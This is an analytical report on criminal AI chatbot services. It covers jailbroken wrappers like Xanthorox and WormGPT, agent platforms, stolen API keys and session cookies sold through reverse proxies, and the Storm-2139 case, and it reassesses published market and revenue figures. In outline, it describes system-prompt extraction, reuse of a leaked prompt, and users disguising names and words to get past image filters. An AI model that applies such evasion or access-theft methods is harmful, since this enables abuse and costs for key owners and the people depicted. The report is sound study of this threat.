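Researchers have looked most closely at Xanthorox, a $300-a-month chatbot that its developer promotes on ordinary websites as well as criminal forums. The developer says it uses custom-built models on private servers and doesn't depend on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* and easily obtained its system prompt. The prompt included instructions to behave like a flirtatious woman and a long jailbreak, and the researchers wondered why anyone would need to jailbreak a model they had built themselves.

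Xanthorox had a prompt telling it to ignore the rules, but that doesn't prove its model belonged to another company. The Mixtral-based WormGPT had such a prompt too, and anyone can run Mixtral privately. Xanthorox's own answers pointed more directly to Google's Gemini Pro. The researchers also tried to work out the exact version from the amount of text the chatbot said it could handle at once, but this evidence is weaker because the chatbot supplied the figure.

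Google then investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models. This is the best evidence available for any of these services because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's answers about itself. But it doesn't show that every answer came from Google's models, and the researchers thought Xanthorox might be using several suppliers.

Xanthorox's responses repeatedly described its fine-tuning data as material about having no inhibitions or restrictions. Sancho and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning did little except remove guardrails and reinforce the persona. A model's description of its own training data is poor evidence, since it may just repeat ideas from the system prompt. But the chatbot also lacked information about fairly recent security flaws, which is evidence against thorough retraining on current hacking material.

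A better test would ask a service and its unmodified underlying model the same questions, and look for criminal knowledge that appears only in the service's answers. This would work best for services built on open-weight models such as GPT-J or Mixtral, because researchers could run the original model themselves. None of these investigations reports such a test, so there is still no good public evidence that retraining has made a criminal chatbot more useful for crime.

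### What an agent platform adds

A chat wrapper gives the customer only text. If the chatbot writes an attack program, the customer must find a target, run the program, make sense of any errors and go back with another question. An agent platform connects the model to other programs that can do some of this work, and passes their results back to the model.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how Trim went from jailbreak tutorials to a product of this kind. Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026 and posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude, apparently to build a reputation. Maor dates the post to 13 March, but Mascellino's article on the same research gives 31 March. Trim was not selling anything yet, so the post looked much like a hobbyist's, except that it appeared on a crime forum and Trim claimed to depend on the methods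 for income.

On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker. The name refers to penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The customer enters a website's domain name, and 14 conventional tools search the site for hidden pages, leaked passwords and known flaws. The tools can also try to guess logins. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 then takes the results and works on the most serious flaws, and GLM-5 writes a report on how to exploit them. Trim advertised a PDF in less than ten minutes.

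This would save a customer a lot of time, but it is hard to tell how much of the work Claude does. One of the conventional tools, Nuclei, comes with more than 3,000 templates for finding known problems, so the platform could produce a long list of weaknesses without any AI. It is also unclear whether Claude decides what to try next or only comments on the results of a fixed series of scans. If it only comments, the product would be closer to an ordinary scanner with a chatbot attached. Trim published a gallery of scans, which suggests that the scanner runs, but Maor's account is based on Trim's posts and includes no test of the platform.

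Trim also said that the hidden prompt for Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Such a leak is plausible, since ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that another Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have extracted Fable 5's prompt on 10 June, a day after the model's release. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because it would show attackers exactly which rules they had to get around. This seems overstated, because much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training, which a leaked prompt doesn't reveal, and Trim was using the prompt with a different model.

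Other sellers also offer agents but describe them in less detail. Kriminal's top subscription includes four, which it advertises for tracing money, developing attacks, analysing documents and creating false identities. Kriminal's code suggests that these agents combine rented models with web search. Customers can also run code in the browser or connect Kriminal to ordinary programming assistants.

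Xanthorox's developer sells Agentex, which supposedly turns a description of ransomware into a ready-to-run program. Sancho and colleagues couldn't test it, but they concluded from a demonstration video that it runs on the customer's computer and gets the code from Xanthorox. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models and free software for connecting models to other programs. The technology site Tom's Hardware quotes Google's list of the components, which includes Hexstrike AI and Open WebUI. Building an agent platform, like building a wrapper, therefore largely means combining existing parts.

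Adding tools also makes a jailbroken service easier to notice, because the supplier sees longer and more explicit instructions. Xanthorox's chatbot couldn't browse the internet, even though its menu had an option for it, and Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer may have been trying not to attract Google's attention. That would also explain why the terms of service banned customers from making phishing sites, even though its advertising called the chatbot uncensored.

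As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a criminal tool advertised as able to create autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used those capabilities in a real attack. Rapid7 reported in June that attackers were not adopting fully autonomous hacking systems in the way that had been expected. Trim's platform appeared ten days after Rapid7 last updated that report. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access and was still looking for partners to help make money from the platform, which used a Claude API key that had reportedly cost $4 from a reseller.

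## How do sellers get access to commercial models?

Sellers of jailbroken access to a commercial model need an account with the company that runs it, preferably one that can't be traced to them. Kriminal's seller seems to just pay for credit, and Trim reportedly bought a cheap key from a reseller. Others use companies' keys without the companies' knowledge.

### Accounts, subscriptions and keys

The simplest way for sellers to hide their identity is to open an account with invented details. They can use up any free trial, then open another account when the developer closes the first. There seems to be no public count of fake AI accounts, but selling fake accounts in general is an established trade. Microsoft's timeline of its legal cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports that a group in Vietnam created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals,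 who used them for spam, phishing and extortion.

Several people can share one paid subscription to save money, but they all lose access if the developer closes it. Brokers sell API keys, or the use of them, and don't have to say where the keys came from. A key might come from an account the broker opened or might be stolen, and the buyer usually can't tell which.

A stolen key already has a paying owner, and it generally works for anyone who has a copy.

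### Why a stolen key is worth money

The owner of a stolen key pays for whatever the thief's customers do, and is at first blamed for it too. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes how the company responds to confirmed, repeated abuse of the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud computing service. Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain, and may suspend their access if the abuse continues. When the key is stolen, that email goes to the victim. If Microsoft then suspends access, the thief loses that key but can carry on with another.

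According to Rapid7, stolen access also gets around limits tied to the user's identity. A thief may also find the owner's source code, legal drafts or customer data in the account. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) adds that the developer's logs show a real customer making the request, which makes the criminal hard to identify. But the logs may still contain the criminal's prompts.

A stolen key works only until its owner or the developer notices, so a seller needs a steady supply. Sellers often keep their keys on a reverse proxy, a server between the customers and the AI companies. The proxy attaches one of the keys to each customer's request, forwards the request and returns the answer. Customers never see the keys, so they can't copy them and stop paying. A wrapper relays messages in much the same way, but a reverse proxy doesn't have to add a jailbreak.

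### LLMjacking and what it costs

In May 2024 the cloud security firm Sysdig reported an attack in which intruders took a victim's cloud credentials (the keys and passwords that control rented computing services) and tried to run Claude with them. Sysdig called this LLMjacking. The intruders' software could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure, and it referred to a free reverse proxy program. Sysdig concluded that the intruders intended to sell access, which is a reasonable guess from the tools, but it did not report a sale.

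Sysdig put the possible cost to the victim at over $46,000 a day. This was a calculation, not a bill. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and Sysdig assumed that the attacker used Claude 2 at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens a minute, in four of Amazon's regions, all day. It averaged the prices of text sent to the model and text the model wrote, which gave 1.6 cents per 1,000 tokens:

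500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate of a victim's costs to more than $100,000 a day, because attackers could now use the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. MSSP Alert, covering the same research, reports that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day.

Information Security Buzz reports that Sysdig later found a proxy in use that had processed more than two billion tokens in four and a half days, at an estimated cost of nearly $50,000, or about $11,000 a day. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 865.59 million of the tokens and $38,951.55 of the cost. That is exactly $45 per million tokens, which suggests that the estimate again used the average of the input and output prices. Long conversations resend a lot of old text as input for each new reply, and input is cheaper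 than output, so the real cost may have been lower.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* reports over a dozen proxies running on stolen credentials, at least one of which sold access for $30 a month. A seller paying full price for $11,000 of use a day would need about 11,000 subscribers at that rate to break even. Sellers with stolen keys don't pay for the use, so they only have to find more keys.

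Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's AI service, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, mostly sexual, and had little to do with fraud or hacking. Sysdig also found sellers catering to people AI companies had banned and to people in sanctioned countries. One user was a student in Russia who wanted help with a university project about a chatbot.

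These figures leave out the more careful users. Some attackers checked whether the victim's account recorded prompts and, if it did, avoided the account or switched off recording. People planning a serious crime have more reason to check, so role-play probably makes up less than 95% of all use of stolen access.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of a business built on stolen keys. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Staff cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In its public posts, Microsoft blames customers for leaving the keys exposed online, but in the complaint it admitted that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them.

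Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that it built two programs to exploit the keys. One, de3u, was a simple page for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through Azure. The other was a reverse proxy that received each customer's description from de3u and forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. The proxy saved the finished image on a server in Virginia and passed it to the customer. The system could also remove the hidden label that identifies an image as made with Microsoft's service.

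Many of these customers wanted pictures that Azure would block, so they needed more than a working key. Azure filters both the request and the result, and it can reword a request to make it safer. According to Microsoft, de3u tried to prevent the rewording and told users when a filter had rejected their request. Users did much of the jailbreaking themselves, in much the same way as hobbyists. They described celebrities instead of naming them, disguised forbidden words, and told one another what worked. Microsoft has since strengthened its filters against these methods.

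The network produced thousands of abusive pictures, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. But of the seven users whom Microsoft sued under placeholder names, three apparently made nothing that broke the company's rules. They seem to have wanted to generate images without paying. Microsoft alleges that saving money was part of the motive for the whole scheme.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Masada announced the case the following month in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, after the court had let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Some members responded by posting personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame their associates, and one described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. That sender had a reason to exaggerate,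 and Microsoft didn't confirm the number.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on 27 February 2025, named Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft accuses the four of developing or supplying the tools. It describes a network in which providers resold access, often at several prices, with instructions for making forbidden pictures. The complaint also accuses Yuen of adapting the proxy to Google's cloud, using apparently stolen Google credentials. Microsoft had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. This is Microsoft's account in a civil case, not a finding of guilt.

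The case has no reported outcome. In a timeline that runs to June 2026, Microsoft credits the case with shutting down the domains that the group used to sell access. The entry includes no judgment or arrest, although the timeline includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases.

### The resale trade in 2026

Sellers can now buy access to other people's accounts instead of stealing it themselves. Trellix found a trader on a criminal forum who uses a bot to buy Claude session cookies in bulk. A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, so a copy can let someone else use the account without the password. The trader's prices depend on the subscription and how much of its usage allowance has been used.

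| Claude subscription | Up to half used | 50% to 95% used | At least 95% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Max 5x | $18 | $7 | $3 |
| Max 20x | $35 | $14 | $5 |

These are the prices the trader pays, so customers presumably pay more. The advertisement doesn't mention where the cookies come from, but Trellix is almost certain they are stolen. On another forum, Trellix found people reselling access to GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models. At least one of them offered rewards for referring new suppliers of cookies.

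Trellix also describes CheapAI, a relay that supposedly charges 65% less than the official API price and adds no filters of its own. If CheapAI passes requests straight to the original model, the developer's guardrails still apply and the customer still needs a jailbreak. Trellix therefore overstates the case by treating this as unfiltered access.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports similar offers. One seller offered brokered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertised several models as a cheap package. Both were new to the forums but quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other members. However, a new seller can arrange endorsements, and Sophos doesn't report buying from either. Sophos also saw forum members asking one another for help with basic setup. An API key isn't much use to someone who doesn't know how to connect it to software, which helps explain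 why people still buy ready-made chatbots.

Some buyers want accounts with looser guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give vetted security teams more freedom, because testing a company's defences can involve the same work as attacking them. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a discussion in which one user called these accounts "the only stable option". Several others asked how to get one, and someone claimed to have paid $500. A seller then advertised such accounts at $140, raised the price in stages to $600, and also offered API keys at 80% off.

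ReliaQuest could not fully verify that the seller had access to sell. Discounts of 65% or 80% are hard to explain unless the access is stolen, comes from some other fraud or doesn't exist. The buyers' questions are still evidence of demand, even if no one can supply the access.

### What customers are paying for

Hobbyists mostly jailbreak models through their own accounts, because they don't need much capacity and often want credit for the result. Fraudsters need a service that keeps working, and prefer one that leaves no record under their own names.

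Heavy role-players don't fit the division between criminals and hobbyists. Sysdig describes a large community that uses SillyTavern, a free program for chatting with fictional characters, which has to be connected to a model. Users connect it with credentials that are paid for, obtained through free trials, or stolen. According to it-daily, people on the message board 4chan and on Discord share tools and techniques for this kind of abuse. Many of them probably want the same unrestricted fiction as other hobbyists, but a company whose credentials were stolen may be paying for it.

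Access may be a larger part of the paid product than the jailbreak. Any number of people can copy a jailbreak for free until the developer blocks it, but access runs out with use, and someone has to pay for more. The cookie trader's prices fit this explanation because they depend entirely on capacity. CheapAI's sales pitch and the three Storm-2139 users who apparently broke no content rules also fit it.

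But some customers need more than access. The forum user who recommended the vetted accounts also complained that even the smartest model was useless without a way past its restrictions. The cookie trader pays at most $35 for an ordinary Claude account, while the other seller asked up to $600 for one with looser guardrails. These prices are only roughly comparable, since one is a buying price and the other an unverified asking price, but they suggest that some criminals will pay much more for fewer refusals. Those criminals would be buying the developer's own permission instead of a jailbreak.

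If Kriminal's seller pays the usual rates, its customers are paying for a jailbreak that someone else maintains, a chat page that needs no setup, and an account in someone else's name, rather than for cheap access. ReliaQuest sees criminals moving towards uncensored open-weight models and accepting weaker answers so they don't have to worry about a ban.

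## How big is the market, and do buyers get what they pay for?

Lin and colleagues counted 212 malicious services, a figure people often quote as the size of this market, but 198 of them were free bots, and the test for including them was lenient.

### How 198 free bots came to be counted

The researchers searched Poe and FlowGPT for words drawn from the paid services' advertisements and found 749 bots. Software flagged 571 of them because their titles, descriptions or visible prompts looked objectionable. The researchers then sent these bots 45 requests, three times each, taken from screenshots in the sellers' advertisements. Of these requests, 35 were for malicious code. They counted a reply as usable if the code compiled, the email was readable or the web page opened in a browser, and did not consider whether the code would have harmed anyone.

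The study recorded 26,730 replies from the 198 bots that passed the test, or 135 each, so a bot could apparently pass with one usable reply in 135. An ordinary chatbot might have passed too, since GPT-3.5 answered 8.7% of Shen and colleagues' questions about malware without a jailbreak, though some of those answers may have been wrong. Nearly all of the 198 bots contained jailbreak prompts, so they weren't ordinary chatbots. But the test shows only that they could occasionally produce usable replies, and only 31 of them produced a usable phishing page.

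The paid market was small. The 25 listings came from 11 sellers, and one seller posted 11 of the listings. The search ended in October 2023 and didn't cover Telegram, where many services now operate, so the count of 14 services is a minimum for that year and a poor guide to the number today.

### Prices and survival

| Service | Advertised price | What the researchers got | Working in March 2024? |
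|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A set of prompts | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A set of prompts | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Access | Yes |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Access | Yes |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Access | No, OpenAI retired its model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Source code | No, OpenAI retired its model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Source code | No, OpenAI retired its model |
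| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Access | No, its website closed |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | Access | No, its website closed |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Nothing, after paying | Never obtained |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Nothing, after paying | Never obtained |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Nothing, after paying | Never obtained |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | Nothing, the seller refused | Never obtained |
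| DarkBARD | $80 a month | Nothing | Never obtained |

The study gives the price range as $5 to $199 a month, although none of the services it lists costs $5 and the cheapest sold messages in batches rather than by the month. It also argues that these services are a bargain by comparing them, unfairly, with Charybdis, a computer worm that cost $399 on an underground forum. The worm was a finished program, whereas a chatbot subscriber gets a month's access and still has to prompt the chatbot to write one, and three months of BLACKHATGPT would cost more than the worm.

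Two of the four services that still worked in March 2024 were sets of prompts, which have no server to shut down. XXXGPT was the only one of the eight monthly subscriptions that the researchers could still use. The free bots lasted better, with 150 of the 198 still available, even though the researchers had reported them to both sites.

Advertisements also stayed online after the products were gone. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up. The shops for WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still online that June, ten months after WormGPT's creator announced its closure. Counting listings or shop pages therefore greatly overstates the number of working services.

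### What WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues also estimated the income of one seller, WormGPT, by adding up the payments that two of its cryptocurrency addresses received between 20 July and 12 September 2023. One address received 0.24141306 bitcoin in 27 payments, and the other received 2.4115588 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in 57 payments. They valued these at $26,783 and $1,542, a total of $28,325, and called the revenue "staggering".

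The dollar values can't be right. They imply a price of about $111,000 for a bitcoin and $639 for an ether. CoinMarketCap's *Historical Snapshot* (2023) lists bitcoin at $26,190 and ether at $1,685 on 20 August, near the middle of the period. At those prices, WormGPT's income was:

0.24141306 × $26,190 + 2.4115588 × $1,685 = $6,323 + $4,063 = $10,386

The choice of date makes little difference. CoinMarketCap's prices for 14 July, shortly before the first payment, give about $12,000, and its prices for 8 September give about $10,200.

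The study seems to have reported the prices of one bitcoin and one ether instead of the value of the coins WormGPT received. Forkast's *Weekly Market Wrap* put bitcoin at $26,745 and ether at $1,543 on 13 October 2023, the day after the researchers stopped collecting listings. Both prices are within $40 of the amounts in the study.

The table converts each total into customer-months (one customer paying €109 for one month). It assumes an exchange rate of $1.09 to the euro, roughly the rate that August, so a month's subscription is about $119.

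| Valuation | Total | Average per month | Customer-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $28,325 | $15,965 | 238 |
| At 14 July prices | $12,000 | $6,800 | 101 |
| At 20 August prices | $10,386 | $5,900 | 87 |
| At 8 September prices | $10,200 | $5,700 | 86 |

The lower totals also fit the payments better. There were 84 payments, close to the 87 monthly subscriptions that $10,386 would buy. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) reports that early subscriptions cost around 60 to 100 euros a month. In the published version, the average ether payment was only $27, although the researchers say they checked the payments against WormGPT's prices. At August exchange rates, the average was $71, enough for one of the cheaper subscriptions. The bitcoin payments averaged $234, perhaps because some customers bought longer licences.

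This estimate covers only two addresses, and WormGPT may have used others. Krebs reported about 200 customers and licences costing at least €500, which would imply an income of at least €100,000, about ten times the estimate. Either most of the money went elsewhere, many customers paid less, or there were fewer of them. The payments also don't show how many customers got a working product. Money kept arriving for five weeks after WormGPT's closure was announced on 8 August, and the total could include the researchers' own payment for access they never received.

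The evidence therefore supports an estimate of about $10,000 to $12,000 in revenue from at most 84 sales. That is a useful sum for one programmer in less than two months, but it is weak evidence that criminal chatbots were a lucrative new industry.

### Sellers who cheat their customers

Lin and colleagues paid for ten services and received seven. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the money and sent nothing, although their websites promised to email access automatically after payment. The study doesn't give the purchase dates, so WormGPT may already have closed when the researchers paid.

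Other buyers' experiences matched the researchers' own. The researchers obtained Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT, which all had consistently good reviews. They did not obtain WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT or DarkBARD, whose sellers were accused by forum users of running scams. Those accusations appeared in separate discussions, so a buyer who read only a service's listing would not have seen them.

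FraudGPT's advertising listed 25 features, from writing malware to checking stolen credit cards. Cisco Talos negotiated at length with its seller and received a login that didn't work. The seller then demanded extra cryptocurrency, supposedly for a "crack", a program to break through the login page of the seller's own service. Several other people told a similar story about the seller, and Cisco Talos concluded that there was no working product.

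Some sellers deliver. SOCRadar paid in cryptocurrency for access from a website that uses the WormGPT name but has no verifiable connection to the original. It received a Telegram bot within an hour but called the experience "mediocre at best". SOCRadar thinks such sites are generally either wrappers or scams, and a customer can't tell which before paying.

Criminal forums offer buyers some protection, because a seller with a bad reputation loses business there. Sophos found that members had filed complaints against the seller of a service called Apex AI in a forum's arbitration section, and that all the complaints seemed to have been resolved. A buyer who pays through an anonymous website or Telegram bot has no arbitrator and cannot easily go to the police.

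### Resold and fake Claude accounts

Swindlers have also followed criminals' growing interest in mainstream models. According to Hughes and colleagues, users of criminal forums began adopting Claude for programming en masse in January 2026, as ordinary industry did. Izvestia's *Код вне доступа* (2026) reported in November that fraudsters were selling Russians fake Claude accounts, and that buyers overpaid with no guarantee of access to the model.

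Other cut-price offers may be real. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) describes resellers who can sell access to leading models at a tenth of the normal price because they obtain it by fraud. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at the identity security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, advertises that it exploits free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon offers on accounts for its AI service.

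Poison Claude's operator can read everything its customers type. A customer planning a fraud would reveal the plan to a stranger who already makes money dishonestly and could copy it, sell it or use it for blackmail. People who buy through intermediaries to hide from the AI company have less reason to trust the intermediary than the company.

Many of these customers may not be criminals in any other sense. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that Chinese-language offers were larger and more numerous than English ones. Okta's researchers thought it highly likely that people in China were using them to get around regional restrictions. Sales of cheap Claude access are therefore a poor measure of demand for criminal AI.

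### MessiahGPT and Apex AI

The price range has widened since 2023. Kriminal charges ten cents per message, and Xanthorox charges $300 a month. MessiahGPT, which Trellix found on BreachForums, starts at $8 a month and accepts only cryptocurrency. Anyone can ask it 50 questions for free without registering.

MessiahGPT's seller claims to have trained a model from scratch on dark-web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered internet text. The model supposedly has 128 experts, 16 of which process each piece of text. Trellix acknowledges that it can't verify any of this, yet it states as fact that MessiahGPT is not a jailbroken commercial model, with only the seller's word as evidence. The price makes it less likely that the seller trained a model from scratch. At $8 a month, recovering even $1 million in training costs would take 125,000 customer-months, not counting the computers needed to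 run the model.

The advertisement compares MessiahGPT with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large, all well behind the leading models of August 2026. It also compares only which subjects each model will discuss, so it wouldn't show that MessiahGPT's answers are good. Ticong found that the public website uses milder language than the forum post and promotes ordinary programming and security testing. Neither account includes a test of the 50 free questions or the number of customers.

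Apex AI costs $100 a month. Its seller is unusually frank for this market, advertising it as ordinary artificial intelligence with "no magic" and warning off anyone who expects a finished virus from a single request. The seller also says the price will soon rise, a common tactic to hurry buyers.

Trellix found a second, possibly related Apex AI on another forum. Its seller says the program, which customers run on their own computers, can plan a whole ransomware attack from a website's address. Several people expressed interest within a day. Trellix treats this as real commercial demand, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the program. Neither Trellix nor Sophos confirmed what Apex AI can do.

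### DIG AI

DIG AI appears to be free. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports findings by the security firm Resecurity, which first noticed the service on 29 September 2025. People reach it through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and don't need to register. Resecurity says DIG AI produced usable malicious scripts, so it is more than an advertisement.

It is less clear how DIG AI was built. The seller says it runs on "ChatGPT Turbo", which would make it a wrapper around one of OpenAI's models. Resecurity found that some programming tasks took three to five minutes and blamed limited computing resources. That explanation makes more sense if the seller runs a model on private hardware, because a wrapper would leave most of the computing to OpenAI. Resecurity also says DIG AI can help produce sexual abuse images of children, which would require an image model. The seller may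 be using several models, or the description may be wrong.

Resecurity describes DIG AI as popular with cybercriminals and organised crime, and reports that use grew in late 2025, but gives no number of users. It found banner ads for DIG AI on several dark-web markets, including some that sell drugs and stolen payment data. The ads suggest which customers the seller wants, but they are weaker evidence of who uses it, especially since the seller also runs a market and can advertise there for free.

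### Evidence of customers

Growth figures for the market often count posts that mention tools, not the tools themselves. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser presented this as an explosion in available tools, but one seller can post the same advertisement many times, and a complaint about a scam also mentions the tool. Halcyon also counted posts about fake voices, fake video and automated call centres, so the increase can't be attributed to criminal chatbots alone.

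Halcyon found that most of what was on sale was stolen or jailbroken access, and that a stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as ten cents. Free trials were common. They let buyers check that a product exists before paying, but they make user numbers a poor guide to income.

The largest apparent customer list comes from a leak in February 2026, when someone posted what they said was the user database, with more than 19,000 users, of one of the open-web sites trading as WormGPT. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the sample looked like real user records, with email addresses, subscription details and information about payment methods. The site's operators had not confirmed the leak.

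If the records are real, far more people signed up for this imitation than paid the two addresses linked to the original. But a user record doesn't prove a purchase, and the list could include journalists, researchers and curious people who had seen the name in the news. The subscription records could show how many people paid and for how long, but no published analysis appears to have counted those records.

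## Do criminals rely on what hobbyists publish?

Some paid services have used prompts or models that hobbyists gave away. It is harder to tell how much sellers depend on this material, because they rarely reveal where a jailbreak came from, and two people can independently write similar ones.

### The 182 recovered prompts

Lin and colleagues recovered 182 jailbreak prompts for their *Malla* study, but only three came from paid services, apparently CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT. The other 179 came from the free bots on Poe and FlowGPT, so the collection is mostly evidence of what people were sharing without charging.

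The researchers compared these prompts with 744 public jailbreaks from two earlier academic collections, one of them Shen and colleagues'. They listed the ten most characteristic words in each group and concluded that the groups were similar in meaning, but they gave no similarity score, and the lists overlap little. The lists for the sellers' prompts and the public ones share three words, "chatgpt", "openai" and "unethical", which could appear in almost any attempt to get ChatGPT to break its rules. The study splits the free bots' prompts into two groups, and each group's list shares two words with the public one.

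The comparison is also partly circular because Shen and colleagues took many of their prompts from FlowGPT, which hosted 73 of the 198 free bots. Some of the "public" prompts may therefore be the same texts as some of the bots' prompts.

### EscapeGPT and the evil confidant

There is better evidence that one paid service, EscapeGPT, drew on a published prompt. Lin and colleagues got EscapeGPT to reveal part of its hidden instructions, which cast the model as a "blackhat evil confidant". The prompt-sharing site JailbreakChat had a prompt called Evil Confidant, whose character has "escaped the matrix" of rules and ethics. EscapeGPT's seller used the name EscapeMatrix.

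The shared phrase alone could be a coincidence, but given the seller's name, the two prompts almost certainly have a common origin. The study gives no date for the public version, so the seller could have written both. If the seller copied the public version, EscapeGPT's customers were paying about $65 a month for GPT-3.5 and an adapted version of a free prompt.

Sellers do some of the work themselves. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* describes criminals in 2023 writing new jailbreaks as developers blocked the old ones. The seller of the Grok-based WormGPT also revised its hidden prompt. A seller could still have copied the original jailbreak from someone else and then had to update it.

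No comparison like the one for EscapeGPT appears to exist for the hidden prompts that researchers have since recovered from Xanthorox and Kriminal.

### Free prompts and paid services produce similar code

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues tested whether free jailbreaks would give a criminal output similar to a paid service's. They first tried the public prompts on GPT-3.5 with one request for malicious code, and kept the 96 that worked. They then combined each of these with the requests from sellers' advertisements, sent each combination three times, and kept the 3,908 replies that contained code. The same procedure produced 146 replies with code from the paid services.

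To compare two programs, the researchers used a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = items found in both programs ÷ items found in either program

Identical programs score 1, and programs with nothing in common score 0. If two programs each contain 20 different items and share 10 of them, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

| Service | How it avoided refusals | Average similarity to other paid services | Average similarity to public jailbreaks | Closest match with a public jailbreak |
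|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Jailbreak | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| MakerGPT | Jailbreak | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| XXXGPT | Jailbreak | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| EscapeGPT | Jailbreak | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Evil-GPT | Older model, no jailbreak | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| WolfGPT (advertised examples) | Older model, no jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| WormGPT (advertised examples) | Open-weight model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

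In the closest match, a free public jailbreak and a paid service produced programs that differed only in their comments. Lin and colleagues conclude that the paid services' code consistently resembled code from public jailbreaks more than code from other paid services. However, WormGPT's average is an exception, and most of the other differences are small. Comparing the closest matches also favors public jailbreaks, because there were about 27 times as many replies from them, and a larger set is more likely to contain a near-duplicate.

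The results for Evil-GPT and WolfGPT show that similar code doesn't have to come from a similar prompt. Neither service used a jailbreak, yet on average their code resembled the public jailbreaks' output about as closely as CodeGPT's or MakerGPT's did. The similarity probably comes from asking related models for the same standard programs. The appendix is therefore reasonable evidence that a customer could have got similar code from a free prompt, but it does little to show that sellers copied hobbyists.

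Finding one that worked might have taken some effort, since about seven in eight of the public prompts failed the first test.

### The developers' closing statement

Some sellers have admitted that free alternatives were just as good. Hughes and colleagues quote a closing statement from people who appeared to be the developers of a widely reported criminal chatbot. The writers called the product nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on the real ChatGPT, and that anyone could also use GPT-J, the free model behind their service.

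The study withholds the chatbot's name and alters the wording of forum posts to protect the people who wrote them. The GPT-J model and a complaint about press coverage both suggest that the chatbot is WormGPT, but the study dates the post to the second quarter of 2024, at least seven months after WormGPT closed. The post may be a late repost, or it may come from another service that used the same model.

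WormGPT's developers had a reason to make their product sound ordinary, because they were complaining that the media had singled them out. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reports that they said they were closing the service because the media attention alarmed them. Since they were closing it, they also had no sales to lose by praising the alternatives.

WormGPT's creator had conceded much the same to Krebs in August 2023, before the closure, but he was still promoting the product and called the size of its dataset "the game changer". The developers made no such claim in their closing statement, which is also consistent with what critical forum members had been saying for some time and with the results in Lin and colleagues' appendix. The developers' motives are a reason not to rely on their word alone, but they were probably right.

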